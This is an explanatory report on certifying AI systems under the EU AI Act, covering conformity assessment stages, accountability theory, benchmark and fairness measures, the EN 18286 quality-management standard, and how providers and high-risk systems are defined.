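# Certification of AI systems and accountability in conformity assessment

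## What conformity assessment is and what accountability means

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, service, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies have long carried it out on toys, machinery and medical devices, and in recent years legislators have extended it to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, requires conformity assessment before "high-risk" AI systems are put on the market or into use. These include systems for recruitment, education and law enforcement. Some companies also buy certificates that no law requires, usually to reassure customers, and some developers of the most capable models let outside auditors examine their work.

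Accountability is separate from conformity assessment. A company can hold a valid certificate for a system that later harms someone, and the certificate alone does not determine who has to explain the harm, to whom, or what happens if the explanation is poor. The terms used in conformity assessment come from engineering standards, while those used to discuss accountability come from political science and moral philosophy.

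### The stages of an assessment

The common definitions come from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the term as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", where a requirement is any stated need or expectation, detailed or general. An assessment can also demonstrate that the requirements are not met. The result is only as good as the requirements, since an assessor can properly confirm that a product meets weak ones.

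The object of a conformity assessment may be a product, a process, a set of data, a management system or a person. An AI company's certificate may therefore cover the AI system itself or only the way the company organises its work, and readers need to check which. ISO and IEC use "scheme" to mean the rules that set the object, requirements and method of an assessment.

A bicycle helmet can illustrate the stages. EU law treats it as personal protective equipment, in the middle of three risk categories.

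- Selection: the assessor plans the work, identifies the helmet model and the requirements that apply to it, and takes specimens in the sizes on sale.
- Determination: the assessor gathers evidence. A laboratory drops helmets onto an anvil and measures the shock inside, and an examiner studies the strap and the design drawings.
- Review and decision: someone checks whether the specimens represented the model and whether the laboratory followed the method, then concludes that the helmet has or has not met the requirements.
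- Attestation: the responsible body issues a statement of conformity, such as a certificate or a mark.
- Surveillance: an assessor repeats some of these activities at intervals, so that the statement remains valid while production continues.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing schemes, calls the decision the "defining activity" of the whole procedure. The reason is that a statement of conformity can cover more than a test result does. When a laboratory drop-tests helmets, the result applies only to the helmets it dropped, but the statement can cover every helmet of that model, including those not yet made. A person or body has to judge that the evidence supports this extension, and in doing so takes on a commitment that the laboratory did not. An accuracy score for an AI system is likewise a product of determination. It becomes part of a conformity assessment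 once someone has compared it with a requirement and decided whether it suffices.

Surveillance varies considerably between schemes. The ISO/IEC draft advises scheme owners to provide enough to counteract incentives to stop complying, while avoiding checks that cost more than the added assurance is worth. According to the technical report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, an outside body examines the design of protective equipment in the middle category, and the manufacturer alone controls production. An outside body also checks samples at random or assesses the factory's quality system, but only for equipment in the highest category.

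Unlike a helmet, software cannot be tested exhaustively. CEN and CENELEC report that under the EU's former medical device directives, outside assessors expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality management system for assessment, including development and follow-up after sale. The current rules no longer require this, but CEN and CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that relies on examination of a specimen and product checks instead. Assessors of AI will probably rely more on documents and company procedures than assessors of helmets do.

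### Activities and assessors

People often use "testing", "audit" and "certification" as if they were interchangeable. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary they differ:

- Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure, for example how often a recruitment system rejects qualified applicants.
- Inspection is an examination that ends in a finding on conformity. Where the requirements are general, it rests on professional judgement, as when an expert considers whether staff can realistically overrule the system.
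- An audit is a process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to establish how far the object meets the requirements. Its object is often a management system.
- Certification is attestation by an independent body. It comes after the evidence and the decision.
- Accreditation is attestation about an assessor: that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

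"Certified robustness" in machine learning is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will not change when its input changes within stated limits. It is different from certification in conformity assessment.

ISO and IEC also sort assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the maker or provider examines its own product. A consultant who audits a company's system on the company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the object, as a hospital does when it tries out a diagnostic system before buying it. ISO and IEC include consumer groups and product regulators among their examples of second parties because these groups represent users. A third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no user interest in the object.

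A first-party attestation is a "declaration", while "certification" requires a third party. Under the AI Act, providers of recruitment and education systems assess their own systems and then declare conformity, so nobody has certified such a system unless its provider has gone further than the Act requires. ISO and IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An independent certifier may therefore still lack impartiality because it wants to keep a paying client. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the Act's use of private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body.

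### The chain of bodies in EU product law

The provider of a certified product is responsible for it. An assessor examines the product if the law or a customer requires it, and an accreditation body examines the assessor. The accreditation body does not assess the product itself, whether that is a helmet or an AI system. Each EU member state has a single accreditation body, which operates as a non-profit public authority. CEN and CENELEC describe accreditation as the last level of public control in conformity assessment, and accreditation bodies must themselves meet an international standard.

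Where EU law requires an outside assessment, the assessor must usually be a "notified body", which a member state has designated for the task under rules on competence and independence. Market surveillance authorities, by contrast, are public enforcement agencies that check products already on the market, certified or not, and can order a provider to correct or withdraw them.

These roles belong to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product safety law since 2008. Legislators write the essential requirements into a law and leave most technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support the law. If a manufacturer follows one, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer completes the prescribed assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and puts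 the CE mark on the product.

The framework lets legislators choose from a set of assessment procedures, or "modules", lettered A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself. Under module B, a notified body examines the design or a specimen, and a further module then covers production. Under module G, a notified body verifies every product. Under module H, the body assesses the manufacturer's full quality system, and the variant H1 adds an examination of the design. CEN and CENELEC match the AI Act's two procedures to A and H1.

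Many AI systems are part of products that other EU laws already regulate. Jacobs and colleagues write that the European Commission built the AI Act on this template to spare manufacturers a duplicate assessment. They doubt, however, that procedures from other product laws suit the risks specific to AI.

The template is under revision. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes joint reviews of the framework, the standardisation rules and the market surveillance rules under the heading "European product act". The law firm CMS, in *EU product rules overhaul*, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the planned adoption date. Jacobs and colleagues note that any change to the modules would reach AI providers only after legislators had written it into the individual product laws.

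### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an inspectorate or a journalist.

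Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes it, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because an ombudsman with no power to punish may still obtain redress. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. This fits certification, where a certifier can withdraw its certificate but only a public authority can order the product off the market.

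On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. A developer that publishes test results for its model informs the public, and the results may be very useful to a regulator or a court. But nobody has held the developer to account unless a particular forum can question it and judge its answers. The same applies to a company that posts a certificate on its website.

The actor is often hard to identify. Political scientists speak of the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software and listed it among four barriers to accountability. The others are the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable, the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and the software industry's practice of claiming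 ownership while disclaiming liability.

Machine learning increases the number of people who may share responsibility for a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) follows a model from the formulation of a task through the choice of data, training and evaluation to deployment and monitoring, with different people at each stage. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company has trained. If a recruitment system rejects too many older applicants, the fault may lie in the original model, in the data a second company used to adapt it, or in the cut-off score the employer chose. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harm to its source as a technical problem that people can address, though a forum will struggle to do it alone.

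Bovens describes four approaches a forum can take. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, call on the person at the top, hold every member responsible for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. He finds the last, individual approach the most morally adequate because it blames people for their own conduct. EU product law relies mainly on the first, corporate approach. It makes one provider answerable for the conformity of the whole system, even when suppliers built parts of it. An authority can then act without first establishing who did what, but this approach does little to identify the engineer or manager whose decision caused the harm.

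Stated requirements also help with the "bugs" barrier. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any single wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%, and may also explain away a general decline in accuracy as a bug. If a scheme has already set the required accuracy and how to measure it, a forum can judge the decline against that requirement. Cooper and colleagues make a similar case for professional standards of care, which provide a baseline for judging deviations but do not guarantee accountability on their own.

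### Four questions for any scheme

Bovens's elements translate into four questions about any assessment scheme: who answers, to whom, on what evidence, and with what consequence. The first two identify the actor and the forum. The third covers explanation and judgement, which both depend on what the forum can see. Cooper and colleagues also ask what the actor is accountable for. In conformity assessment, the stated requirements define this in advance, at least on paper.

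The questions apply to every link in the chain, assessors included:

| Who answers? | To whom? | On what evidence? | With what consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Market surveillance authority | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity, the authority's own checks | Order to correct or withdraw the product; fines |
| Certificate holder | Certification body | Results of surveillance | Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
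| Assessor | Accreditation body | Assessment of its competence, impartiality and consistency | Restriction or loss of accreditation |
| Accreditation body | Accreditation bodies of other countries | Peer assessment | Loss of recognition abroad |

The "to whom" column does not include the person harmed by a faulty system. Cooper and colleagues argue that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. They add that membership can be hard to settle, because when a system makes more errors for one group, the provider might owe an explanation to the whole group that bore the higher risk or only to the member who was harmed. A rejected job applicant has no part in the dealings between provider, certifier and accreditation body, and generally has to complain to a public authority or go to court. A statement of conformity may be of limited use there because,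 according to ISO/IEC, its assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

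## Setting the criteria, from performance scores to safety and ethics requirements

An assessor can only check an AI system against requirements that have already been written. In the early 2010s there would have been few, because researchers judged a system mainly by how often it gave the right answer. The AI Act includes accuracy among its criteria, but also covers the data behind a system, the records it keeps and whether people can overrule it. These newer criteria are harder to apply because someone has to decide what counts as failing them, and the European standards bodies are still working on most of that.

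### What an average score hides

Researchers have long measured progress in AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. In the ImageNet challenge, held every year from 2010 to 2017, teams entered programs that labelled photographs. The organisers ranked the programs by how often the right label was missing from their five best guesses, and the winning error rate fell from 28% to about 2%. Using a single score made the programs easy to compare and gave many researchers a common target.

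An average can hide large differences between groups of people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed this in *Gender Shades* (2018), a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They found that existing face datasets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, about 80% in one and 86% in another, so they built a new set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They classified the faces by skin type and gender and calculated error rates for each combination.

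| Program | Error rate, all faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The average also depends on who is in the test set. IBM's program misclassified 12.0% of darker-skinned men and 7.1% of lighter-skinned women. Its overall error rate would have been 5.8%, less than half the figure Buolamwini and Gebru measured, if the test set had been 5% darker-skinned women, 15% darker-skinned men, 30% lighter-skinned women and 50% lighter-skinned men.

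Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Publishing error rates by group probably pushed the named companies to improve, although some might have updated their products anyway.

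*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed making such reporting routine. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. It states the intended uses, the uses the developer advises against, the data used for testing, and the results for relevant groups and combinations of groups. Model cards are meant for disclosure and set no minimum performance, so a developer could report a 35% error rate for darker-skinned women and still have filled in the card correctly.

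### From seven principles to Articles 9 to 15

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements. They were voluntary and went well beyond performance. Legislators later drew on them for the AI Act, where Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems. The correspondence is only approximate:

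| Requirement of 2019 | Main place in the AI Act | What the provider has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | The people overseeing the system can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | A continuing process for finding and reducing risks; appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
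| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 for data; data protection law for most of privacy | Training and test data that suit the intended purpose |
| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13 | Automatic logs; instructions that let the deployer interpret the output |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of Article 10 | An examination of the data for possible biases, and measures against them |
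| Societal and environmental well-being | None in Articles 9 to 15; voluntary codes of conduct elsewhere | Nothing mandatory |
| Accountability | Article 11, and Article 17 on quality management | Technical documentation; written procedures and responsibilities |

Some principles lost much of their content when they were written into law. Fairness became largely a duty to examine data, and no article caps the difference in error rates between groups. A provider whose system performed as unevenly as those in *Gender Shades* might still be in breach, because Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights and discrimination law applies separately. But an authority would have to argue the case, because the Act gives no figure to compare the result with.

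Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The provider must state that level, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions should cover performance for specific groups where appropriate, which makes part of the model card a legal requirement.

A system must meet every requirement, so an assessor cannot combine the results into one score and let a strong result on one article offset a weak one on another. A recruitment system that ranks candidates very accurately still fails if it keeps no logs, or if recruiters have no practical way to set its ranking aside. Thorough documentation does not make up for poor accuracy either.

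An assessor also examines different things under each article. Article 15 mostly covers how the system behaves, Article 11 covers technical documentation, and Article 9 covers a process inside the provider's organisation. Under Article 9, the provider must judge that the risks remaining after its precautions are acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider therefore needs a pass mark before it starts testing, but the Act does not specify one.

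### Turning a value into something a system can fail

"Humans should remain in control" is a value that almost any system can claim to respect. The AI Ethics Impact Group, a mainly German group of researchers, offered a way to make such statements checkable in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). It breaks each value down into criteria, and each criterion into indicators that someone can observe. A conformity assessment also needs a threshold, which is the result that separates passing from failing. For human oversight of a recruitment system, the steps might look like this:

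- Value: people keep control over decisions that affect applicants.
- Criterion: recruiters who review the system's recommendations notice the wrong ones and correct them.
- Indicator: the share of wrong recommendations that recruiters overturn in a test.
- Threshold: at least 75%.

Suppose recruiters review 1,000 recommendations on whether to interview a candidate, and a panel has already established that 50 are wrong. The recruiters overturn 40 of the 50, or 80%, and the system passes. But they also overturn 95 of the 950 correct recommendations. After their review, 105 decisions are wrong (the 10 errors they missed and the 95 they introduced), compared with 50 if no one had reviewed the recommendations.

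The indicator was incomplete, because a recruiter who rejected every recommendation would have scored 100%. A second indicator can fix this by limiting the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overturn. If recruiters overturned 2% of them, they would introduce 19 errors, and the total after review would be 29, fewer than without oversight.

Even with both indicators, the numbers 75% and 2% need a justification, and statistics can provide only part of it. Someone has to weigh the harm to an applicant who wrongly loses an interview against the hour an employer wastes interviewing an unsuitable candidate. The test conditions matter too, because recruiters who know that a sample contains planted errors may check more carefully than they would on an ordinary afternoon with 200 applications to review.

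Some oversight criteria concern the organisation rather than the result. In an inquiry into the Commission's own use of AI, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about maladministration by EU institutions, proposed training staff on the errors AI systems make. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability*, she also wanted internal procedures to make clear that staff are encouraged to depart from a system's suggestions in specific situations. An assessor can check both quickly by reading the procedures and training records. These measures make good oversight more likely but do not show that reviewers catch errors, so a scheme that relied on them alone would be easy to pass.

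### What existing measures cover

Providers looking for indicators have plenty to choose from, but the choice is uneven. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 257 computing papers and extracted 791 measures of how well AI systems adhere to ethics principles. They sorted the measures under eleven principles that an earlier survey had found in AI ethics guidelines around the world. Four of the eleven account for 717 measures, about 90% of the total:

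| Principle | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 |
| Transparency | 167 |
| Privacy | 112 |
| Trust | 84 |
| The other seven together (freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability, responsibility) | 79 |

The rows add up to more than 791 because some measures fall under more than one principle. A large number of measures does not mean a principle is well covered, since many may be variants of one another. The low number for responsibility is still a problem for anyone who hopes to assess accountability by measurement.

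For conformity assessment, the more serious gap is the lack of clear thresholds. Only 213 of the measures, about 27%, came with an explicit statement of what result would be good or bad, and few of the papers behind those discussed where to set the threshold. (Rismani and colleagues call this statement a "criterion", whereas here a criterion is the condition that a measure is meant to check.) Most of the 213 concern fairness and treat equality between groups as the good result, which real systems seldom achieve. Practitioners then fall back on rules of thumb, such as requiring a disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. For transparency, Rismani and colleagues found criteria such as "good explanations should be sparse", which leave the person applying them to decide how sparse an explanation must be.

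Most measures also examine parts of a system in isolation. Rismani and colleagues counted 453 that assess the model and 337 that assess its output, but only 201 that assess the interaction between the output and its user. Measures of human oversight belong to this last group, which includes acceptance rates (how often people follow an AI system's suggestions) and measures of how much those suggestions change people's decisions. Both can indicate over-reliance. But a high acceptance rate is harmless when the suggestions are right, so an assessor also has to know which ones were wrong.

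Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced, and no paper that discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring. Their review searched databases for papers published up to August 2023, so it largely misses the work that followed the spread of general-purpose chatbots. It also leaves out measures that companies use but don't publish. Even so, a provider that takes a fairness or transparency measure from the research literature will usually have to set the threshold itself.

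### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Developers of general-purpose models often report scores on safety benchmarks for qualities such as truthfulness, moral judgement and resistance to misuse. Richard Ren, Steven Basart, Adam Khoja and colleagues examined in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether these scores contain information that ordinary capability scores do not. For dozens of language models, they statistically combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

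Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements. Resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, had much less to do with capability. More capable models scored as less safe on a benchmark of knowledge useful for building weapons. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present general progress as progress on safety if they reported only benchmarks that improve with capability. They studied the models of 2024, and the pattern may differ for current ones.

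A certifier can reasonably care less than a researcher about whether a score correlates with general capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers, it may well meet a requirement on accuracy, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation matters when someone offers the score as evidence for a different requirement. A model may score well on moral questions because it understands what the examiner is asking, and that tells an assessor little about what the model will do when a user asks it for help with a fraud. To assess a requirement about conduct, the assessor needs to test how the model behaves in such situations.

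### The request for standards and the missed deadlines

The AI Act leaves most of these choices to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, is responsible for the work, and its experts join through national standards bodies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the standards: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Most of them match Articles 9 to 15 closely.

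Following a standard is voluntary. A provider can meet the Act's requirements in other ways, but then it has to demonstrate compliance itself. For a provider that follows a standard, the European Commission says the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove compliance. A published standard creates this presumption only once the Commission has reviewed its text against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Until then, a provider that follows the standard may comply with the Act, but authorities need not presume that it does.

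The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives April 2025 as the original deadline for the standards and August 2025 as the extended one. CEN and CENELEC missed both. When legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they cited the lack of standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

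By October 2026, only one of the standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, was complete. The others were still in development, including the one on logging, which CEN had in draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and developers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

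Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Official Journal published its reference on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

### What EN 18286 requires and leaves out

A quality management system is an organisation's set of procedures and responsibilities for making its products meet requirements. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one, and EN 18286 describes what it should contain. The Commission asked for a new standard because the existing international one for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, has different aims and definitions.

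The draft that CEN and CENELEC circulated for comment in October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows the approach, although the final wording may differ. It defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements. The general quality standard ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations, so a system could satisfy every customer and still lack quality in this sense. The provider has to:

- identify which legal requirements apply to each system, and keep the list under review;
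- write a strategy for meeting them, including a strategy for managing data;
- assign responsibilities, starting with top management, and make sure that staff are competent;
- control design, testing, suppliers and later changes to the system;
- monitor the system after release, report serious incidents and correct failures.

For each of the Act's essential requirements, the provider then chooses how to show compliance. It can use a cited harmonised standard, "common specifications" that the Commission has adopted, another standard, or a technical solution of its own. In the draft's example, a maker of AI fall detectors relies on a method it developed internally after a detailed risk assessment, and that method provides the product's specific requirements.

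The clauses on management therefore require the provider to decide systematically, and record, how accurate a fall detector must be, how many missed falls are acceptable, and how reliably a carer should notice a false alarm. They do not set these levels themselves. The draft leaves the technical detail on risk, logging and the other essential requirements to its companion standards, most of which have not been finalised. An assessor could thus find that a provider has followed EN 18286 and still have no agreed basis for judging whether the product is good enough.

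The draft is similarly open on fundamental rights. It counts interference with those rights as harm, and its definition of severity includes the number of people at risk, whether the harm is irreversible, and whether children are affected. A note adds that this does not imply a numerical measure. An annex describes how to consult affected people, but it is "informative", which in standards means that it is guidance and not mandatory.

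The standard's presumption of conformity is correspondingly narrow. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standard gives companies a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with Article 17. The European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself. Whether or not the presumption can extend to Article 17, the citation of EN 18286 supports at most a presumption about how the provider is organised, not about whether a recruitment system is accurate or its users can control it.

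### Who should write the standards

If thresholds involve value judgements, it matters who makes them. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies. These bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are private organisations with long experience of product safety but little of fundamental rights. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, while civil society groups often cannot, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards.

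Standards bodies also sell their texts, so a rejected job applicant may have to buy the document that defines acceptable treatment. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case mainly about toy safety, that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

Defenders of standards argue that without them, twenty-seven national authorities would each have to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, and a provider could pass in one country and fail in another. Legislators would also struggle to write test methods into a statute and keep them up to date. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) says in *AI standardisation* that with standards, the same quality and safety requirements apply across the EU and companies know exactly what they have to meet. The essay *Making digital regulation work* calls standards the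 cornerstone of compliance with the Act, but adds the condition that the process be inclusive.

The process is more open than the word "private" suggests. Officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, and an EU-funded programme has supported more than 900 European standards experts across digital technology. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But observers do not draft the text, and taking part does not guarantee influence over it.

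*EU's AI standards process faces probe* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025) reported that the European Ombudsman examined the Commission's role in the process after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying. The group argued that the Commission had done too little to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. In her opening letter, the Ombudsman pointed out that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and, before citing a standard, verify that it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover.

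The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she credited the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and with meaningfully reviewing their texts. She also noted that the Commission is working to increase civil society's participation. She still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

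This partly answers the objection, because a public institution does check the standards before they gain legal effect. However, the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, so the Commission had to explain itself to her and CEN and CENELEC did not. Her suggestions are not binding, and they came six weeks after the citation of EN 18286, so they can only influence later standards. She was also judging the Commission's conduct, not whether a particular threshold is fair.

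Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt focus on that last problem in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). They argue that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer hard ethical questions themselves. But if these bodies only record existing consensus, which Laux and colleagues found to be the usual practice at one major standards body, developers and users are left to settle the hard questions in private, while the standard creates a false sense of safety. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 fits this description fairly well, since it requires providers to choose their own measures and document them. That may be reasonable in a management standard that has to serve both fall detectors and recruitment software. The standards on accuracy and human oversight will be a better test of whether the criticism applies.

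Laux and colleagues prefer that standards require developers to disclose their ethical choices, so that those who buy and use a system can judge whether the choices suit their setting. A recruitment provider, for instance, would have to state which definition of fairness it used and how much that reduced accuracy. This would keep standards bodies from deciding questions they have no mandate to answer. It would also give deployers more work, and a small employer may not know what to do with the information. An authority would find it easier to penalise a provider for failing to disclose a choice than for making a bad one.

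## Deciding who is responsible and which assessment route applies

Before anyone assesses an AI system under the AI Act, a company has to work out who the provider is, whether the system is high-risk, and which procedure the Act prescribes. The company normally decides all three itself. If it makes a mistake or reads the rules in its own favour, the result can be that nobody assesses the system. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the rules on all three points.

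### Who counts as the provider

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the system is free. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, so a bank that builds a recruitment tool for its own personnel department is both provider and deployer. The same is true if the bank hires a contractor to build the tool and uses it under its own name.

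Other firms in the supply chain have narrower duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, gives them as follows:

| Role | Who it is | Main duties on conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative | A firm in the EU that a provider from outside the EU must appoint | Verify that the provider has done the assessment and drawn up the documents; keep them available for ten years; end the mandate and inform the authorities if the provider breaks the rules |
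| Importer | A firm in the EU that brings a foreign company's system onto the EU market | Verify that the provider has done the right assessment; hold the system back if there is sufficient reason to think it does not comply |
| Distributor | Any other firm that supplies the system | Check for the CE mark, declaration and instructions; stop supplying a system it has reason to think does not comply |
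| Deployer | The organisation that uses the system | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; monitor it and report serious incidents |

Importers and distributors mostly check that documents exist. An importer has to verify that an assessment took place but does not have to repeat the assessment, so an importer could in good faith pass an inaccurate recruitment tool if the paperwork was complete. These duties still give an authority someone within the EU to question when the developer is outside it.

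### When someone else becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on all the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies involved can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
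- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

An organisation can easily change the purpose of a general-purpose chatbot by accident. Suppose an employer buys a chatbot that its developer sells for drafting and summarising, uploads 300 CVs and asks for the ten best candidates. The employer has not altered any code, but it has probably become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. It would then need technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a signed declaration.

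The developer's marketing can affect who is responsible, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A developer that advertises its chatbot for screening CVs cannot easily claim that the employer invented this use.

When a new provider takes over, the original one stops being the provider of that specific system. An authority therefore has one company to hold to account, but it may be the company that knows least about how the model was trained. Article 25 tries to make up for this by requiring the original provider to cooperate. The amended text lists what that includes:

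- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and ways the system can fail;
- targeted technical access, including for testing.

The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In the chatbot example, a sentence in the terms of use could leave the employer with every duty of a provider and no right to the developer's documents. It is reasonable not to make a developer support a use it has ruled out. But developers can easily make such a sentence standard, and an employer that has already started ranking candidates would probably have to stop.

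Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the company that builds it, specifying what information, technical access and other help they will provide. This applies, for example, when a recruitment firm builds its product on another company's language model. People who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The July 2026 amendment also introduced fines for failing to cooperate or to sign an agreement, which a small firm can cite when it negotiates with a very large supplier.

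For products, the manufacturer is usually responsible. A lift company that sells a lift with an AI safety component under its own name is the provider of that component, whoever developed it.

### Whether the system is high-risk

Article 6 has two pathways for classifying an AI system as high-risk, one for products and one for listed uses. On the product pathway, the system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product.

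The amended Act defines a safety component more precisely, as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or that would endanger people or property if it failed. An AI feature that only makes a lift more convenient or energy-efficient does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone. This pathway also excludes products that need third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

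The other pathway covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system intended for one of the listed uses is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). To qualify, it must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be intended for one of four limited roles. In recruitment, they might look like this:

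- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter to a candidate;
- detecting departures from past decision patterns, such as a recruiter whose ratings have suddenly become harsher, without replacing human review;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating applications.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as likely performance at work. Almost any tool that scores candidates therefore cannot use the exemption from high-risk status.

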